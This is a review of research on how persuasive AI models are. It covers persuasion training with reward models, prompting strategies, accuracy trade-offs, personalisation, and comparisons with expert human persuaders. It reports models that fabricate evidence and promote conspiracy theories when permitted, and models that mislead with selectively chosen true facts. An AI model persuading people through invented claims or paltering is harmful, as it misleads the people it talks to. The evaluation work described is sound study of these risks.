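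A threshold based on training computation would be a poor way to pick out the most persuasive models. Suppose a rule required persuasion tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, would need testing. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen1.5-72B, which used about a thirtieth as much computation, would be exempt, although its estimated effect in the first experiment was 8.7 points, compared with 8.4 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 would also be exempt, although it used about a fifteenth as much computation as GPT-4o and did exactly as well in the second experiment. The rule would also miss small models deliberately trained to persuade.

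The two versions of GPT-4o have the same estimated training computation, but the later one was about 3 points more persuasive, roughly what the slope predicts from a hundredfold increase in size. A rule based only on computation would not require a new test after such an update. To catch these changes, regulators would also have to require a new test after substantial post-training, whatever the model's size.

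## The effect of post-training and prompting

Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. To find out how much post-training can add, Hackenburg and colleagues themselves trained models to be more persuasive in the second and third *Science* experiments. They also varied the system prompt in all three experiments. The best training method and the best instructions each added a little over two points on average, more than the researchers expect from ten times as much computation. Both also tended to make the models less accurate.

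### Two kinds of persuasion post-training

Both methods reuse conversations from the first experiment, for which the researchers knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. For imitation, technically called supervised fine-tuning, they selected about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and adjusted the model's weights so that it would produce similar replies.

The other method adds a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers made theirs by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations and their outcomes. When Gareth sends a message about net zero, the persuading model drafts at least 12 replies, the reward model scores them, and Gareth sees only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the persuading model's weights, but Hackenburg and colleagues still count it as post-training because they use the term for any adaptation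 after general training.

The researchers tested each method alone and both together on a small and a large version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. The table shows the persuasive effects in points.

| | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Across both models, the reward model added 2.3 points to an average of 7.3, an increase of about a third. The gain was 51 per cent for the small model and 28 per cent for the large one. Imitation added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. It may have helped so little because some conversations succeed when the participant is easy to persuade, and copying the model's half of those teaches nothing useful. A reward model is trained to predict outcomes, so it can also learn from conversations that failed.

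The reward model helped commercial models much less. In the second experiment it made no measurable difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the third, where it chose from 20 drafts, it added 0.8 points on average. Over the two experiments the gain was 0.6 points on an average of 9.8, or about 6 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's drafts more alike, so the reward model has less to choose between.

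### Can a small model match a large one?

With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B had an effect of 9.0 points. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about fifty times as much computation, had an effect of about 8.5 points in the same experiment. The difference is within the margin of error, so the small model was roughly as persuasive as the large one. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, gaining those 3 points through size alone would have taken about eighty times as much.

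Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems from open models and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. That is plausible, but their own small model relied on a large commercial one, because the reward model that chose among its draft replies was a version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted to do without OpenAI would need to train another model to score the drafts, and collecting the data for that may be a bigger obstacle than computation. The researchers had tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes, and they have not published the raw logs.

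The small model also matched only an older competitor. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was well ahead of it, although the researchers had not trained that version to persuade. The two GPT-4o versions differed by 3.5 points across all conditions of the third experiment, so OpenAI's undisclosed changes had a larger effect than either of the researchers' methods.

The method could probably be more persuasive than it was in this study. The reward model chose between drafts written under the same rhetorical instructions, so it could pick the best story but couldn't switch to statistics for a person who would respond better to them. The researchers expect that a version able to choose between rhetorical approaches would be more persuasive. They also used the scores only to select replies, whereas a developer could use them to retrain the persuading model.

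### Eight sets of instructions

Anyone who can write a system prompt can change how a model argues without training it. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. The basic one simply told it to be as persuasive as possible. Six others named a strategy or offered a mixture, and can be illustrated with Gareth's conversation about net zero:

- *Storytelling* uses personal experiences and narratives, such as a family whose bills fell after they insulated their house.
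- *Social norms* emphasises that other people, especially people like Gareth, support the policy.
- *Moral reframing* connects the policy to values he already holds, perhaps duty to his grandchildren.
- *Deep canvassing*, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, draws out his views at length before offering arguments.
- *Debate* combines rhetorical techniques found in speeches in the British Parliament.
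- *Free choice* describes all the strategies and lets the model use any of them, or none.

The remaining instruction, which told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, did best overall. The table shows how each strategy compared with the basic instruction, in points, and the average number of checkable factual claims the model made per conversation.

| Strategy | Difference, all experiments | Difference, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
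|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

The average effect was 8.3 points with the basic instruction and 10.6 points with the instruction to supply facts, which is the 27 per cent increase that the paper reports for prompting.

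The ranking was different in the first set of conversations, which covered the ten original issues. There, the debate instruction came first, at 2.0 points above the basic instruction, while the instruction to use facts and evidence was only 1.4 points above it. Many of those conversations were with small models, which may lack the knowledge needed to supply evidence when instructed to. Among commercial models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o gained more from the evidence instruction than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o did.

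Some theories of political psychology predict that appeals to values or group loyalty should persuade people better than facts do, because people resist facts that threaten their political identity. Hackenburg and colleagues agree with research suggesting that new information shifts most people's views toward the position it supports, whatever they thought before. Voters, for instance, are easier to persuade about candidates they know little about.

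But the experiment compared the strategies only when AI models used them. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and Gareth may not feel listened to when software asks about his views. Deep canvassing also uses turns for listening, and he was free to leave after two. The researchers acknowledge that a human canvasser at his door might do better with the same approach.

### Conversations compared with written messages

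GPT-4.5's conversations were 52 per cent more persuasive than the 200-word messages it wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues note that smaller studies had not found such an advantage.

However, a participant in a conversation can raise objections and get answers, and also reads far more text than someone who receives a single short message. Comparing the conversation with a message of the same length would have better tested whether the exchange itself matters.

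The advantage of conversations over written messages had also gone a month later. Among the people who answered the follow-up, GPT-4o's conversations had initially shifted opinion by 8.8 points and its written messages by 6.1. After a month, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0. The follow-up is too small to rule out a remaining advantage of a point or so, but a campaign interested in opinions on polling day would have less reason to prefer a chatbot than the immediate results suggest.

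### How the researchers counted and checked claims

Because the instruction to supply facts worked well, Hackenburg and colleagues propose that models persuade mainly by providing a lot of information. They measure this with *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Someone could look up "wind supplied a quarter of British electricity last year", for example, but "many people worry about their bills" would be hard to check. Despite its name, the measure is a count and not a rate per hundred words, so a conversation can score higher simply by being longer.

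There were too many conversations for people to check, so the researchers used GPT-4o, which extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then looked up each claim and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, with a short justification and sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages to validate the procedure. Their claim counts correlated with the model's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) uses the same procedure to check whether telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent changes the facts the chatbot gives them.

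These high correlations show that people and the model rank messages in much the same order, but not that they give similar scores. A model that rated every message ten points too low would have the same correlation. The researchers also chose messages to cover the whole range from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than in a random sample. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the validation doesn't cover the models whose accuracy fell furthest. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

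### How much the number of claims explains

Instructions that produced more claims generally produced larger persuasive effects. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the correlation at 0.77, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so it could be anything from weak to nearly perfect. On average, each additional claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. In another analysis, across all the combinations of model, training, instructions and personalisation, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable differences in persuasive effect, and for 75 per cent among models with their developers' own post-training.

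Researchers randomly assigned the model's instructions, so the experiment shows that telling a model to supply facts causes it to make more claims and causes people to change their minds more. It does not show that the additional claims caused the additional persuasion, because the same instruction may also have made the replies longer, more concrete or more authoritative. To isolate the effect of the claims, researchers would have to vary their number while keeping everything else about the reply the same.

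The number of claims may not be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, the social norms instruction produced almost three times as many claims as the basic one but was 0.9 points less persuasive. That most people support a policy is a checkable claim, but apparently not a very effective one. The instruction to supply facts added about 17 claims and 2.8 points, or 0.16 points per claim, about half the average rate.

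The explanation fits the reward model's effect even less well. With the reward model, the two Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would increase their persuasive effect by about 0.35 points, but it rose by 2.3. Most of the gain probably came from something other than the number of claims, such as choosing claims that answer the participant's objection.

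Other evidence does suggest that AI models persuade partly by giving information. Conditions in which participants said they had learned more also tended to be more persuasive, although participants may have reported learning more because they had changed their minds. In a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, which reduced its effect by about 4 points. However, these limits changed the length and timing of its replies as well as the amount of information.

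### More persuasive, less accurate

Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. The rate was lower in most of the conditions that persuaded people best.

| More persuasive condition | Accurate claims | Comparison | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), told to supply facts | 62% | Other instructions | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, told to supply facts, second experiment | 56% | Other instructions | 70% |
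| GPT-4.5, told to supply facts, third experiment | 72% | Other instructions | 82% |
| Most persuasive combinations | 70% | Average combination | 84% |

The number of inaccurate claims a person reads rises faster than these percentages, because the total number of claims rises too. When told to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, more than nine of which would be inaccurate at the rate in the table. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten claims, about two of which would be inaccurate.

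Training had mixed effects on accuracy. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models, and OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 lowered it by 12.5 percentage points. Imitation, which barely affected persuasion, raised it by 4.9 percentage points. Persuasiveness can increase without a loss of accuracy, as it did with model size among the open models, although the most effective methods in this study usually reduced accuracy.

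### Do false claims persuade?

False claims might make a model more persuasive, because they can be tidier and more striking than the truth. Or the model might make mistakes because it produces many factual claims, including some it has no reliable information about. In that case, a more accurate model could be just as persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. When they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to supply facts, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of more extensive lying. They also found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

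These arguments were about policies, where true evidence usually exists on both sides. A model that has to defend a false conclusion may depend more on false evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued either for it or against it. When the model was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points if it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 if it argued against it. These figures compare people's answers before and after the conversation, without a control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among controls.

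In the next experiment the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points when it argued against them, about as much as before, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. The share of clearly false claims in those conversations fell from 23 to 6 per cent.

Some of this drop occurred because the model did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was told to, and often argued against it instead. In the conversations where it did promote the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect. Losing the false claims thus seems to have reduced the model's persuasiveness by about a third. This figure is approximate because the two experiments recruited participants separately and the model may have complied more readily when a theory had better evidence behind it.

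The remaining two-thirds shows that a model can mislead with individually true facts, by choosing only the suggestive ones or leaving out the context that explains them. This technique is called *paltering*, and a fact-checker who looked at each sentence would find little to object to. Even in the quarter of conversations rated most accurate, GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories, by 5 points when it had to be truthful and by about 11 when it did not.

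A model's persuasiveness does not rise in proportion to how often it makes false claims. In a final experiment, Costello and colleagues gave newer models permission to invent evidence. When promoting conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41 per cent of the time and raised belief by 23 points, while Gemini 3 Pro made them 89 per cent of the time and raised belief by 16 points. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of lying, but this result would be hard to explain if false claims were the main source of their persuasiveness.

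People's own judgement seems to give them limited protection against AI that argues for false answers. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders were significantly more convincing when they argued for true answers than for false ones, but AI persuaders were not.

The evidence suggests that when a model argues about policy, inaccuracy is largely a by-product rather than a source of its persuasiveness, but that false claims do help when the model argues for a false conclusion. Requiring accuracy would therefore weaken some of the most harmful uses of a persuasive model while leaving most ordinary persuasion intact.

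### What a test of the released model leaves out

A developer who tests a model as released measures it with one set of weights and one way of choosing replies. If Meta had tested Llama 3.1 8B against an alert threshold of 8 points, a result like the 5.9 in the second experiment would have been well below it, but the same weights produced 9.0 when the reward model chose the replies.

Keeping the weights secret prevents outsiders from retraining a model on their own machines, but they can still request several replies and use a reward model to choose one. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, though the gains were smaller than for the open models. Changing the system prompt is easier than using a reward model, and it made more difference for commercial models.

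To estimate what someone could achieve by combining everything, the researchers looked at the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, and about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points. An evaluator who reported only the overall average would have substantially understated how persuasive the same models and methods could be.

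Even 15.9 is not an upper limit, because it reflects only the methods one team had tried by May 2025. Evaluators can get closer to the limit by using the strongest known instructions and selecting from many drafts. If a model's weights will be public, they can also train it to persuade before testing it. They would still have to allow a margin for undiscovered methods, especially with open models, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights.

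## The effect of personalisation

Personalisation tailors a model's arguments to one person, unlike better training and prompting, which change how it argues with everyone. In the largest experiment, personalisation added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. Several smaller studies appear to have found much larger gains, but most of their headline results do not compare personalised messages with the same model's ordinary messages. Personalisation also covers very different practices, and researchers do not yet seem to have measured the one that may matter most, which is using months of stored conversations to argue with someone.

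### Four kinds of personalisation

Suppose a campaign runs a chatbot that argues for net zero, and Gareth starts talking to it. The chatbot could use four kinds of information about him:

- *Demographic facts.* The system prompt says that Gareth is 52, left school at 18 and votes Conservative.
- *A psychological profile.* The prompt describes him as reserved and conscientious, going by a questionnaire or by software that infers personality from social media posts.
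- *The current conversation.* Gareth mentions that he drives a van for a living, and the model replies with the cost of charging an electric one.
- *Stored conversations.* The product has kept months of his chats, which may cover his debts, his marriage and the arguments that have changed his mind before.

Demographic facts describe a group, and two 52-year-old Conservative voters can disagree completely about net zero. Stored conversations are about Gareth himself, so an experiment on the effect of using one kind of information is weak evidence about the effect of using the other.

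### Demographic facts and stated opinions

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues supplied personal data in three ways. In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial opinion score and written explanation to the model's prompt. In the second, they trained models to imitate conversations, about half of which came with the participant's opinion and explanation plus nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue seemed. In the second and third experiments, they also trained the reward model on personal data, then randomised whether it received the participant's details when choosing between draft replies.

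Compared with conversations that lacked the personal data, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5 per cent. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, since the interval excludes zero, but it is small compared with the 2.3 points from telling the model to supply facts.

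*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known debate experiment that seems to contradict this. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans debated online for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Each person received a topic, such as school uniforms, and a side to defend. Some opponents were also told the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the proposition being debated.

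Compared with people who debated a human without access to their personal data, those who debated GPT-4 with access to it had 81 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate (interval 26 to 161 per cent). This figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) nevertheless cites an almost identical number as evidence of the power of personalisation.

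Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of the data. The original paper reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but that came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that the odds were 48.7 per cent higher with personal data, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent (P = 0.07). They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation gives GPT-4 an advantage.

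The corrected result is compatible with no gain and with more than a doubling of the odds. It is this imprecise because each of the two GPT-4 groups had only 150 people. On a scale of 0 to 100, with the adjusted standard deviation of 15 points used earlier, groups of that size give 80 per cent power only for differences of about 5 points or more. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points with the same power would take about 19,000 people per group. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the smaller one could not have reliably detected the gain that the larger one found.

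The debate format may also have affected the result. Participants had to defend their assigned side, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4 their opinions tended to move towards that side. An opponent had to overcome this tendency before any persuasion would show in the results. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences in each of three rounds, so it had little chance to learn about the person from the debate. Demographic facts might therefore help more in that setting than in a nine-minute chat.

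### Messages for the right person and the wrong person

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested written messages instead. Microtargeting means tailoring a political message to an individual or a small group. While participants took the survey, software inserted their demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompt and produced thousands of different messages. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, some read one tailored to attributes they did not have, and others read one written without personal information. The table shows the effect of each type of message in points, compared with a control group.

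| Issue | No personal information | Correct attributes | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Correct targeting did better than the generic message only on digital privacy. Wrong targeting did equally well there, so the tailoring cannot explain the advantage. On average, correct targeting did 1.4 points worse than the generic message, which could be due to chance (P = 0.226). This estimate and its P value imply an interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the gain from targeting, which is evidence against a large gain but compatible with the 0.43 points in the *Science* study. Using more attributes did not clearly help either, with each additional one adding an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20).

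The choice of comparison group can reverse the apparent effect of targeting. Correctly targeted messages scored 1.7 points above wrongly targeted ones and 1.4 points below generic ones, although neither average difference was statistically significant. A researcher who had compared only correctly and wrongly targeted messages might have concluded that targeting helps. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern for donation appeals. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, but appeals tailored to the right person beat generic ones in only one.

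Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups poorly, or may have reduced a varied group to a stereotype that put readers off. The best case for a policy may also have little to do with who is reading it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics that the result should not be treated as final, and said they expected future experiments to find some advantage from personalisation. The evidence that personalisation makes political messages more persuasive remains weak. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

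### Psychological profiles

The strongest evidence for personalisation comes from experiments that matched messages to people's personalities. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 participants, using GPT-3 and an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants rated which advertisement in each pair was more effective, then completed a personality questionnaire.

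People who were one standard deviation more extraverted than average favoured the advertisement tailored to extraverts by 0.40 standard deviations (interval 0.16 to 0.63). Openness to experience and conscientiousness also predicted preferences, but agreeableness did not. When the researchers repeated the test with 471 people, the figure for extraversion was 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39). Telling participants that an AI had tailored the advertisements to personality made no significant difference.

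These participants compared an advertisement for people like themselves with one for their opposites, the comparison most favourable to personalisation. Only the last experiment, with 297 people, compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. Matz and colleagues present its result as further support for personalisation.

Most of the results are also ratings of the messages, and people can like an advertisement without changing what they plan to do. The researchers therefore asked participants in some experiments how much they would pay. In one, with 192 people, a one standard deviation increase in extraversion was associated with an offer of $33 more for the phone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. But each person had seen several versions and could compare them. In a stricter experiment, 320 people saw only one version each. They rated a matching advertisement as more effective,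 by 0.25 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.47), but the effect on what they would pay was only 0.04 (−0.19 to 0.27). For political speeches about the climate, the effects were 0.23 on ratings and 0.08 on donations, and again only the effect on ratings was significant.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also relied on ratings. Two groups, of 440 and then 804 people, saw ten real political advertisements and rated an advertisement as more persuasive when it suited their own level of openness. Such results are compatible with a small effect on opinions, because the ratings measure how persuasive people find a message, not how much it changes their views. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also treats the two outcomes as distinct, citing experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy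 without consistently changing their donations.

### Why tailoring may add so little

Personalisation can only help if different people respond best to different arguments. If statistics moved everyone by 9 points and stories moved everyone by 7, a campaign should send everyone statistics, and information about individual recipients wouldn't help. But if half the population moved by 10 points for statistics and 6 for stories, and the other half did the reverse, sending everyone the same type of argument would move people by 8 points on average. Sending each person the type that works better on them would raise the average to 10.

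A model also has to work out which half Gareth belongs to. If his demographic details let it guess correctly 60 per cent of the time, the average effect is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6, or 8.4 points, a gain of only 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small result as support for theories that people respond to messages in much the same way. But in this invented example people respond very differently, and the gain is still small because demographic details predict those differences poorly. If months of stored conversations let the model guess correctly 90 per cent of the time, the gain would be 1.6 points, so a small effect from demographic details doesn't imply a small effect from memory.

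Another possible reason is that an ordinary conversation already gives the model much of the information it needs. In the first *Science* experiment, the extra data were Gareth's opinion and his reasons for it, which he might well repeat in his opening message. Models in both groups could adapt to what he said during the conversation, so the experiment measured only the added benefit of having information in advance. This can't be the whole explanation, because targeting also failed to improve written messages, which readers can't reply to.

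It remains uncertain whether a model is more persuasive when it adapts to what someone has just said. Conversations persuaded people more than written messages did in the *Science* study, but they were also much longer. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. A better test would compare two conversations of equal length, one in which the model responds to the person and one in which it delivers prepared arguments regardless of what the person writes.

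### Stored conversations

Commercial chatbots increasingly remember their users, but *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most persuasion studies tailor messages to opinions or demographic facts. Personalisation of any kind is rare in this research. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used it.

The closest experiment on memory concerns advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 992 people who discussed personal relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the model kept nothing between sessions. In another, it received a summary of the earlier sessions, and in a third, a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about personality, life events and hobbies.

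After the first session, both personalised groups reported taking up less of the model's advice than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that a model that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. That can't easily explain the result for the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember on the first day. They think the model's instructions to personalise may have lowered that group's uptake. By the fifth day the gaps had narrowed considerably.

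At the end, participants looked for new uses for a household object while an AI made suggestions, some of them impossible. Neither kind of personalisation led people to accept more of the impossible ones. The memory group accepted on average 0.48 more plausible suggestions than the control group (with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.90). Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and did not correct it for the many comparisons they made, so it may be a chance finding.

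Memory also seemed to encourage people to reveal more. Participants in every group included more personal details in their messages over the five days, but the increase was faster in the memory group. If that pattern continued for months, the model would have more and more personal details to draw on. In an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues summarise, giving the chatbot access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend and to believe that AI is conscious, though it did not make the chatbot more appealing. Neither trial tested whether people who feel this way are easier to persuade.

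Five days of relationship advice are a poor proxy for months of conversation on all sorts of topics, and the model in that trial was not trying to change anyone's opinion. None of these experiments gave a model a record of which arguments had previously worked on the same person. They also didn't test how persuasive a model is when trained on one user's preferences, although users in another study by Kirk and colleagues preferred such models to ones given the same kind of information in a prompt. Researchers are only beginning to study models that adapt to physiological signals. *Sensed but Not Told* examines a model that adjusts to a person's bodily responses without telling them.

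Researchers could test the effect of long-term memory with existing methods. They could recruit people who have used a chatbot for months and, with their consent, let the model read the stored conversations of a randomly chosen half of the participants before it argues for a policy. With about 1,400 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a gain of 1.6 points.

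## Comparisons with people, effects on behaviour, and how long they last

A gain of one or two points from better instructions or stored conversations is easier to judge when compared with what a skilled person can achieve. In typed conversations, leading models have changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. AI conversations also get people to sign petitions and give small sums to charity, but conversations that change opinions more do not reliably lead to more action. Much of the effect on opinions about policies and candidates fades within months.

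### Finding strong human opponents

Early comparisons between models and people gave contradictory results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies and found AI about as persuasive as people on average, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). The results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. In many of these studies, the human persuaders had little reason to try hard.

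In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took it alone, some while chatting with a human persuader, and some while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. To give human persuaders a reason to try, the researchers paid them when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The table shows how often quiz takers gave the answer the persuader argued for.

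| Persuader argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| Both together | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

These percentages include answers people would have given without any persuasion, so they don't measure persuasive effects. Someone who would get 70 per cent of the questions right alone could ignore the persuader and still give the answer the persuader wanted 70 per cent of the time when that answer was true, and 30 per cent of the time when it was false. The difference between Claude and the human persuaders is more informative, because both argued about the same set of questions.

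Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues link this to quiz takers discovering that the AI was unreliable. An experiment with one conversation per person would not detect this kind of decline.

The human persuaders in that study were still amateurs. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for stronger opponents in their study of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models. It first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the researchers revised and retitled the preprint in November. It contains four experiments, each with an analysis plan registered in advance, and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The 295 human persuaders belonged to five groups:

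- ordinary people recruited through Prolific
- the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament
- debaters who had competed at world championships
- the debaters again, after coaching
- professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The experts could win cash bonuses of £1,000. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

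The conversations in the first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an unrelated chat with an AI. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from using AI-written text. They also instructed every model to supply facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study.

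The canvassers shifted opinion by 6.9 points more than the unrelated chat did (interval 5.4 to 8.5), and the models shifted it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5). Tadepalli also estimates the models' lead over the debaters at about 5 points.

Only 19 canvassers took part in this comparison, so the researchers had to allow for differences between individual persuaders. A thousand conversations with 19 people are not a thousand independent tests of what canvassers can do. Suppose canvassers' true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, and opinions have the adjusted standard deviation of 15 used earlier. The standard error is then

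√(3²/19 + 15²/1,000) ≈ 0.84

and about two-thirds of the quantity under the root comes from the small number of canvassers. The resulting interval of about 1.6 points either side is close to the one reported. Recruiting more canvassers would have narrowed it more than holding more conversations with the same ones.

The models had an advantage in this contest because their instructions drew on tens of thousands of earlier conversations in which researchers had measured what changes Prolific participants' minds. The debaters had practised on such participants but received no feedback on how persuasive they had been.

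### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, a coaching tool gave the debaters that feedback, but the AI still won. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

The researchers also tested a model that had to write like a debater, with messages of about 51 words sent after about 92 seconds. The models did not reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted it every day:

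new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 61 by the halfway point, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5, or 41 words. This matches the model's average length to the debaters' over the whole experiment, though it doesn't match the length of each message.

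The coached debaters tied with this slower AI, and the gap between models and people almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of factual claims. The models' advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much they can write in the time available.

The result also suggests that the medium matters. A message of 51 words every 92 seconds is about 33 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. A champion debater who has to type loses much of the speed that an ordinary debate rewards. These experiments don't show that a model would be more persuasive than the same debater in a spoken argument, or than a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

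### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants exchanged text messages for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm. A control group had an unrelated conversation. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

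The table shows the increase in the average donation compared with the control group, in pence, with 95 per cent intervals where available.

| | June 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.2 (11.3 to 23.1) | 21.3 |
| Canvassers | 6.4 (0.0 to 12.8) | 6.6 |
| Ratio | 2.7 | 3.2 |

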